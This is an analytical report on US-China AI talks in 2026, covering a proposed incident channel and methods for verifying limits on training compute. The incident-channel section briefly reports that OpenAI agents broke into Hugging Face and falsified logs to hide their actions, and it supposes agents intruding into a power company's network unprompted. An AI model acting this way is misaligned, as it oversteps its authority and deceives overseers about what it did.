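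The governments differ on the name of the talks and on when they start. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while the Chinese foreign ministry still refers to AI. Chinese officials treat the September session as the first, whereas the American account in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* places the first talks in November.

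The choice of official negotiators matters more for unofficial diplomacy. In Geneva, White House and State Department officials represented the United States, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue suited those officials because its members had spent years working on defence and nuclear policy. By 2026 the negotiators who needed advice worked on tariffs and trade, and an American who had served under Biden was unlikely to have much influence with them.

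In a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, Bessent set out what he expected from the next meetings. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the governments would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and discuss how to keep human judgement in command. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit.

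The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This sounds much broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government included the new agreement in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

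China's account of the understanding is vaguer than the American one. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. In *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems, and asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at once. Jiang had proposed a shared definition two months earlier to prevent this confusion. Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

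It is also unclear whether the officials' own November meeting took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the meeting for 27 November and were again preparing it within the trade negotiations. There seems to be no public account of it or its results. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the incident channel still needs

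The incident channel could do the most practical good of anything the governments have agreed since May, but they have not said how it will work. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network without anyone ordering them to, the American company would have to notice and tell its government. American officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report, and call someone in China who had the authority to respond.

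Each step in setting up and using a US-China channel for AI incidents could fail. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for notifying each other. He suggests existing AI safety institutions could supply the technical staff. Early information about an incident might also be wrong. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs to hide what they were doing.

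The experts also differ about what should count as an incident. Kyle Chan of Brookings would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks any incident affecting nuclear command should be reported quickly to both leaders. Separating accidents from attacks is useful because a government may be willing to report its own company's accident but is much less likely to report an attack it ordered.

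Earlier hotlines between the two countries have a poor record. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary called on the military line and the Chinese side did not answer. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that no Chinese official wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days. Better equipment would not shorten that delay, and an automated cyberattack might be over in minutes.

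Sun Chenghao of CISS is more hopeful. He told The Straits Times that the channel would not need strategic trust because both countries are vulnerable. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures could help each side find out what had happened before assuming the worst.

Jiang published his hotline proposal only days or weeks before 20 September, when Bessent said that the United States had suggested a notification system. That is probably too little time for the proposal to have led to the suggestion, and hotlines are a familiar idea. Unofficial groups are better placed to influence the details, because they have already practised with scenarios and debated terms, and the governments now need definitions that both can use.

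### What former negotiators expect

To find out which subjects the two governments could usefully discuss, Kimmel polled people who had taken part in official US–China dialogues under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and a second group involved in current unofficial talks on AI safety. Each person rated twelve subjects from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make real progress, and for their value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

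Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials expected much less of it to succeed. They rated the feasibility of only two subjects above 50 per cent. One was nuclear risk, on which the governments had already reached an agreement, and the other was using new AI models to find and repair weaknesses in open-source software. Participants in unofficial talks were more optimistic about almost every subject and considered them more urgent.

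When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four subjects did best:

- preventing AI models from helping people make chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons;
- biosecurity controls on the models themselves;
- risks from non-state groups;
- renewed talks on nuclear risk.

How many people answered is unclear, and neither group is representative. People who take part in unofficial dialogues presumably believe that talking to China can work, while former officials remember the talks that failed. Kimmel gives several examples. China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets online "with the intent of" helping their companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent.

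The difference between the groups is still useful to know. Members of an unofficial dialogue may think the hard part is over once they agree on a proposal, when the officials who have to defend it at home have hardly begun to make the case for it. The former officials may underestimate how much a serious AI accident could change what governments will accept.

Some of the main subjects were already on the official agenda. After the September summit, Bessent said that future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. The scientists who met in London in April had also focused on such groups, but the overlap probably has more to do with both governments' fear of terrorists than with lobbying.

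Kimmel also thinks the US government should ask the public for comments on AI, as it did on a new US–China trade board after the May summit. Companies, academics and safety organisations could say which problems need the other government's help. This would also reach experts who have never attended an unofficial dialogue.

### Limits soon or information first

People who support talks with China disagree about what the talks should achieve. Some want the two governments to negotiate limits that each can verify. Kimmel describes one such proposal, Plan A, under which countries would declare their computing power and pause the training of AI systems by 2029, through agreements modelled on arms control. Supporters of Plan A can point out that a channel for reporting incidents is used only after something has gone wrong, and that a warning is of little use if nobody can regain control of the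 system.

Kimmel calls such scenarios "wide-eyed" and instead wants a small working group that starts by sharing information and gradually moves to technical and political cooperation. He argues that China is behind in AI and may see a deal as a hidden attempt to keep it behind. It has behaved similarly with nuclear arms, building up its arsenal rather than accepting limits while it has fewer weapons than the United States.

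The American lead in AI creates a second difficulty. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan's view that Trump's confidence in this lead makes him more willing to allow talks, though Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both men are right, neither country has much reason to accept a limit now, because the United States would give up its advantage and China its chance to close the gap.

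The two governments could compromise by discussing what each requires of its own companies. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) suggests that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This would require more of companies than an incident channel, but each country could enforce its own rules without inspecting the other's laboratories.

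The Cold War offers some support to both camps. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, two months before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, so better communication did not prevent limits. But talks that only exchange information can continue indefinitely. The main question is whether AI will develop slowly enough for a gradual approach, and people who expect dangerous systems within a year or two have good reason to be impatient with it.

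### Suspicions of containment

Many Chinese officials and commentators suspect that American concern about safety is partly an excuse to hold China back. Kimmel mentions a recent article in Chinese state media that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. The Chinese government argues more cautiously that safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers.

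Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, made a related complaint at a meeting in Shenzhen on 7 November 2026. 吳 reports in *中美AI博弈｜崔天凱指美切走大蛋糕* that he joked that China cannot steal America's rice bowl, because the Chinese eat with chopsticks and the Americans with knives and forks. He said that governments should stop stretching the idea of national security and remove obstacles to scientific and educational exchange. He also thought it foolish to approach a field named after intelligence with fear and suspicion. Cui wanted the two countries to cooperate on controlling risks, but he objected to the restrictions that accompany safety talks.

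American critics likewise suspect that China may drag out negotiations to avoid changing anything, while using the meetings to look responsible. Kimmel accepts that both governments may sometimes want to talk without acting, but he does not think this rules out progress on dangers that threaten both.

The Chinese suspicion has some basis in what Americans say and do. In his September essay, Dario Amodei argued for slowing down AI but also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

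Kimmel proposes leaving export controls to the economic negotiations and using the AI dialogue for shared risks. Since September, however, the AI dialogue has been part of those negotiations. The American official who leads the dialogue also defends the chip restrictions, which makes it harder to convince the Chinese side that safety is a separate matter.

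## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked, and who is working on it

Shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, gave another reason not to agree to an AI slowdown with China. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He thought AI differed from the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union because the United States could not check whether China was keeping an AI agreement.

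How well compliance can be checked depends on what was promised. Nobody can check a promise to develop AI responsibly, since two honest people could disagree about what would break it. Verification researchers therefore start by turning a policy into a claim that evidence could disprove. War on the Rocks published a deliberately demanding example, in which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and allow monitoring of it. The example assumes that both countries want to avoid surprises and that neither expects a small, temporary lead to give it a lasting monopoly.

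### Turning a limit into arithmetic

"Compute" is the amount of calculation that goes into an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists compute among the most promising things to check, because nobody can build frontier AI without it. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that AI chips are also easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects.

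Suppose two governments agree that no training run may exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. A data centre has 10,000 chips, and each can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, about as many as NVIDIA's widely used H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of that speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so in that time the data centre could perform:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

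This is three times the limit, which the data centre would reach in 29 days. But it might spend those 90 days running existing models to answer users' questions, which the agreement allows. Inspectors would therefore need to know both how many chips there are and what they were used for.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND, adapt a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. They divide the problem into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

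- the developer did the work it declared;
- that work complied with the rules;
- the known data centres did no other large-scale AI work;
- nobody has a large data centre that they have not declared.

A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks and will pick the easiest. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, a well-informed cheat will hide a data centre. The system then has about a 30 per cent chance of catching the cheat, however good its other parts are.

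### Counting the chips

A register of chips would work much like the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material. Manufacturers would record the serial number and buyer of every AI chip, and owners would report when they sold, moved or scrapped one. Inspectors could then compare the number of chips that left the factories with the number that owners declared.

The register would have to be very accurate. If factories had shipped a million chips and owners could account for 99 per cent of them, the missing 10,000 would be enough to fill the data centre in the example.

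In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) think tracking the chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. This is partly because few factories make the chips, and partly because developers are learning to spread a single training run over many small sites, which are hard to spot.

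Inspectors would visit each declared data centre and count its chips, then install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately if they let the inspectors in.

Servers in known places could also help to verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers could narrow the area further. The chip would sign each reply with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted that key could reply from somewhere else, so the method needs chips that resist tampering.

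Some of these methods may be available sooner for enforcing American export controls on AI chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for enforcement methods that are feasible in about a year. They cover checks on where chips are, whether buyers are legitimate and what they use the chips for. The US Commerce Department, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out these checks.

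Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same methods could help monitor international agreements, and using them to enforce chip controls would certainly provide practice. But Chinese officials who already see talk of safety as an excuse for containment might be reluctant to accept a system that was first used to enforce those controls against China.

### Accounting for what the chips did

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. Scher and Thiergart describe a partial solution called compute accounting. The operator logs every job and the number of chip-hours it took, and inspectors confirm as much of the log as they can. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

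In the example, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours at 40 per cent of full speed, but only 4.6 million at 60 per cent. Inspectors would therefore have to assume that a cheat's software was more efficient than usual. If they assumed 40 per cent and confirmed that all but 5 million chip-hours had gone on permitted work, they could miss a run done at 60 per cent.

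Power meters can expose crude lies in the log. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them use up to 7 megawatts before cooling. An operator could not credibly claim that the chips had been idle for a month if the meters showed them drawing several megawatts. It is harder to tell from power use alone whether busy chips are training a model or running one, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that this method would work against a determined government.

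Inspectors can learn more from network traffic. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange corrections to it, called gradients. A device called a network tap can copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the log.

Inspectors could also limit how fast data moves between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still run a model and send out text, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

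As a rough example, a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and a full set of corrections to those numbers is about as large. Sending one set over a connection limited to one megabyte a second would take more than two days, and training requires sending many thousands of them. The same connection could carry over 100,000 words of text a second. Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, so inspectors would have to review the limit regularly. But they would not need to see any code, and Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology would probably be enough.

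### Repeating a sample of the work

The most direct way to check a declared calculation is to do it again. Nobody could afford to repeat every training run in full, so inspectors would check a random sample:

1. During training, the operator regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, along with the data and code for the next segment of work.
2. The operator gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record. This is a short code calculated from the file, and changing the file would change the code, so the operator cannot rewrite the record later.
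3. Inspectors choose some segments at random.
4. They load the saved model for each chosen segment, repeat the calculation, and compare the result with the next saved copy.

If 1 per cent of the declared segments are false, a random check has a 99 per cent chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment.

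That number of checks hardly depends on the length of the record. If a run has 100,000 equal segments, inspectors repeat 0.3 per cent of the work. For the data centre in the example, a separate cluster of 100 similar chips could repeat that share in 27 days.

If only 0.1 per cent of the segments were false, 300 checks would have just a 26 per cent chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 3,000. But falsifying so little would hide too little computing to be of much use. To disguise a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, this data centre would have to falsify about a third of its record, and eight checks would probably expose it. A government could instead spread the run over 100 similar data centres and falsify about 0.3 per cent of each record. Inspectors would then need around 930 checks in total, fewer than ten per data centre, which would still be manageable as long as they could sample every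 data centre.

It also assumes that repeating a false segment always exposes it. But two honest runs of the same calculation can give slightly different results, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, which a cheat could exploit. If each check recognised a false segment only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78 per cent chance of catching the cheat instead of 95. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of recognising data and code designed to fool this kind of partial check.

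Re-running the work also requires the model, the data and the code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Both sides would have to trust the inspectors' cluster not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### Chips that vouch for themselves

Some chips can already produce evidence about their own work. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then record what the chip does and sign the record. Confidential Computing lets two parties run a program on their combined secret data without showing that data to each other. For example, a developer supplies an encrypted model and an inspector supplies an encrypted test. Both approve the program that will run the test, the chip runs only that program, and a digital signature confirms the result.

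If the result is just "pass" or "fail", the inspector learns very little about the model. Each result carries at most one bit of information, so even a thousand tests would reveal at most 1,000 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion.

NVIDIA, Huawei and Google have all built or announced versions of this technology, but the chips are hard to trust. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions, and a country that did not make the chip might suspect that its maker had left a backdoor.

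A separate device beside the chip could be easier to trust, because both countries could examine it before installing it. One proposed design puts a secure processor next to the AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips.

Compliance could also be checked without trusted chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that relies on network taps and tight control of what information enters and leaves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) similarly proposes fingerprinting all the data going into and out of a cluster.

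### Asking the people who work there

Inspectors can also interview staff or protect those who report violations, and neither method needs new technology. A secret training run would probably involve dozens of people. If 50 employees knew about it and each had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 64 per cent. With ten employees, the chance would fall to 18 per cent.

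These figures are based on each employee having an independent chance of blowing the whistle, but a government would pick loyal people and intimidate the rest. The Soviet biological weapons programme kept going despite its enormous workforce. Baker and colleagues accept that nobody knows how well whistleblowing would work, because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. They suggest narrow programmes in which staff report confidentially rather than in public. They add that better lie detectors might help with interviews, but governments could easily abuse them.

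### What three reports expect

Harack and colleagues are the most optimistic of the three groups. They think governments could already verify some agreements on AI, such as one to pool resources for a shared project. They think governments cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but expect this to be possible after about five years of serious effort. Their plan requires special-purpose equipment in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, because no army wants a rival to examine its drones in detail.

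This optimism is more convincing because it assumes a deliberately difficult scenario. Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and better algorithms quickly reduce the compute needed. Militaries and intelligence agencies also use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover.

Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about a limit on training. They think it is difficult to show that known data centres are complying with one, and write that most of the methods they review need years of research. They still think many agreements could be verified soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors and cameras can track chips that cannot report their own location.

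Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and examined more than 20 methods for checking compliance. They found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, but many of these answers are still theoretical. They expect that cheats could evade the methods based on chips and sensors until researchers make much more progress. Whistleblowing, interviews and ordinary intelligence work are available sooner but less certain.

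Their main recommendation is to combine independent methods. Three methods that each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation would together have an 87.5 per cent chance, if they really were independent. But a government that bribed the inspectors and threatened the staff would defeat two methods at once.

The reports agree on most of the technical points, partly because they share authors. Scher contributed to the Oxford report, as did Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors. The reports also imply that governments face a political choice between letting foreign inspectors into their data centres, which a verified limit next year would require, and spending several years developing devices to replace them.

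### What scientists can do without permission

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods partly by whether the other country has to give access. The same question can be asked about each step from an idea to a working system:

| Step | Can scientists do it alone? | Who else has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Define checkable claims and publish calculations | Yes | Nobody |
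| Search satellite images and public records for large data centres | Yes | Nobody |
| Build a prototype and try to defeat it | Mostly | Whoever owns the chips and pays for the work |
| Try a method on a real training run | No | The AI company |
| Protect staff who report violations | No | The company, and the state through its laws |
| Build new security features into chips | No | Chip designers and manufacturers |
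| Keep a complete register of chips | No | Manufacturers and owners, and a state that can compel them |
| Inspect a rival country's data centres | No | The rival state |
| Set up a data centre that both countries trust | No | Both states |

Scientists working alone can do useful preparation, but they cannot verify a limit on training. Satellite images may show a large building and its power supply, but not what the computers inside are doing. The seismologists in Geneva likewise depended on governments for their stations.

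An AI developer could let researchers install taps and meters in one of its data centres, or re-run part of a training run, without waiting for a treaty. The site, unlike a missile base in the 1980s, belongs to the company, which in most cases could agree to this without asking its government. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support verification tools like these, but their employers could do much of the early testing.

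### What rivals could safely share

American and Chinese scientists would both need to trust any method their governments used to check each other, which is a reason to develop it together. But joint work, like the scientists' dialogues, could also help a rival build better AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which subjects are least dangerous to share. It considers whether joint work would make AI more capable in general, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm.

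Verification does fairly well by these tests, because measuring how much compute a training run used does not teach anyone to train a better model. The paper also favours work on shared procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident, since such procedures mostly record what both sides already know.

They consider it riskier to share computing infrastructure, which a rival could use for other purposes, or methods of testing models. Testers try to get the best possible performance from a model, and the techniques they find can also be used to improve models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their systems.

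Verification research could reveal details of a data centre's security to inspectors, and a partner could secretly build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the technology openly and paying people who find flaws. This would help with the design, but a government could still tamper with individual devices afterwards. To detect this, the two countries could make more devices than they need and let each side take some apart at random.

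Earlier agreements suggest how to limit what inspectors learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries could fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. In the early 1960s, the American government also shared the basic design of locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union without revealing how the weapons worked.

Bucknall and colleagues do not claim to have found the best subjects for cooperation, and they do not compare the benefits. Two co-authors, Siddiqui and Conor McGurk, worked for the Safe AI Forum, which has an interest in finding safe subjects for its dialogues.

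On 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper discusses how to turn policy goals into checkable claims and describes three approaches to checking them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by their names, the first relies on inspections and audits, the second on evidence that a calculation took place as declared, and the third on equipment installed around the chips. The paper presents the approaches as complementary.

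The paper returns to mutual checking, which the scientists at the London dialogue had left out of their statement seven months earlier. The authors write that the methods vary in maturity, and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing, and discussions with governments and industry. The paper does not commit either government to anything, but it shows that researchers from both countries can describe the problem together, which matters because each government is more likely to listen to its own experts.

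### Prototypes and money

The best-documented test so far involved a government and a company from friendly countries. According to Baker and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute used Confidential Computing to run private safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot showed that an outside body can test a model this way when both sides want the test to succeed. It provides much less evidence about what would happen if one side tried to cheat.

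Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes two firms working on harder cases. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot system that re-runs AI work, with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. It is also studying how to measure power use and confirm that a chip's memory has been wiped.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to H100 servers in a research cluster so that a government-funded team can attack it. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is sensible because a company that sells or promotes a device has little reason to look hard for its faults. Amodo's account is evidence that the equipment exists, but it gives no detection rates, so it doesn't establish that the equipment catches cheating.

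Publishing failures could also help people exploit them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on verification could serve as a guide for evaders. But keeping all of it secret would also be a problem, because a rival government is unlikely to trust a device it cannot examine. Researchers could publish the device's design and test results, but wait to describe any weakness until its builders have had time to repair it.

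No joint US-Chinese team appears to have tested any of this equipment. The closest precedents still come from nuclear verification, such as the experiment on the cruiser *Slava*.

Funding for this work seems modest. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million and that Britain's AI Security Institute has one of nearly $90 million. Both budgets are mainly for testing models, and only part of either could go to verifying agreements.

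The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its official dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technology together. Official support would help with steps that companies and scientists cannot take alone. But according to Lee and Hedlin, China has no single equivalent of the British and American institutes, so it is unclear which Chinese body would take part.

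### Whether checking would give away secrets

Companies do not want rivals to see their models, and governments do not want foreigners to know how their armies use AI. The usual reply, made in both the United States and China, is that cryptography and secure chips let inspectors check a claim without seeing the information behind it. An article in Lawfare explains how the two countries could verify a treaty without revealing their secrets. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security centre, Dong writes that developers can already prove some facts to outsiders without revealing a model's weights or data.

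The reply is sound in principle, but a proof is only as trustworthy as the equipment that produces it. The Oxford researchers think existing chips are good enough for calculations that are not very sensitive. For the most sensitive ones, they expect governments would have to invest heavily in secure data centres. A treaty could start with commercial data centres and leave out military ones, but a cheat would then have an obvious place to hide a training run.

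With a register, each country would also know where the other's data centres are, which could be useful in a war. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

### Whether better software makes the limit useless

A limit on compute restricts capability only indirectly, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. If the compute needed for a given result halved every year, after three years a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve as much as one of 8 × 10²⁵ today. A government could train a dangerous model with an eighth of the chips needed today, which it could hide more easily. Chips are also improving, so the number of chips needed would fall even faster.

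Baker and colleagues accept that a fixed limit probably cannot hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems and give people time to prepare defences before others can build equivalent ones. This aim is more modest than a permanent ban but might be quite valuable, since a few years would be enough to repair vulnerable software or improve the screening of DNA orders.

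Governments could also lower the limit as software improved, though inspectors would then have to monitor smaller data centres. They could slow the production of chips or restrict the large experiments that lead to better algorithms. Restrictions on experiments would affect much ordinary research and be harder to enforce, because a promising idea can fit on a single page.

### Whether a country could hide a data centre

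Random checks cannot find a data centre that nobody has declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates, from a single study, that monitors could detect a hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s. It notes that the study does not establish the smallest facility monitors could detect, and that researchers have done little work on deliberate concealment.

If 10,000 chips were the real threshold, it would be too high for the example's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, because a hidden site with 5,000 chips could reach that limit in 58 days. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same site more than a year and a half, which would give inspectors, defectors and intelligence agencies more time to expose it. A limit that governments can verify may therefore have to be higher than the one safety researchers would choose.

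The best way to deal with hidden data centres is to track where AI chips go. This is easier for new chips than for those bought before a register existed or already smuggled. China also makes some of its own AI chips, which an American register would not cover. The United States and China would have to declare their factories' output to each other and allow inspectors to check it.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking an AI agreement would be no worse than those that governments managed with nuclear weapons. It recommends setting up an incomplete system early, with enough legal authority for governments to close the gaps quickly if they later want a stricter agreement. By this reasoning, a chip register with known omissions would be a reasonable start, though it would not prove that nobody is cheating.

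Sacks was therefore largely right that no one could have verified a limit on training with the equipment that existed in September 2026. He was wrong to say the same of every commitment, and the three reports give good reasons to think that more commitments will become verifiable if governments pay for the research and allow access.

They would also have to decide what to do when a check fails. Even if a compliant data centre failed only 1 per cent of its checks by accident, 300 checks would produce about three false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating more closely, and if necessary temporarily shutting down the chips concerned. The IAEA refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China both have a veto there. If one of them broke the agreement, the other would have to respond itself, probably by imposing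 sanctions or dropping its own limits.
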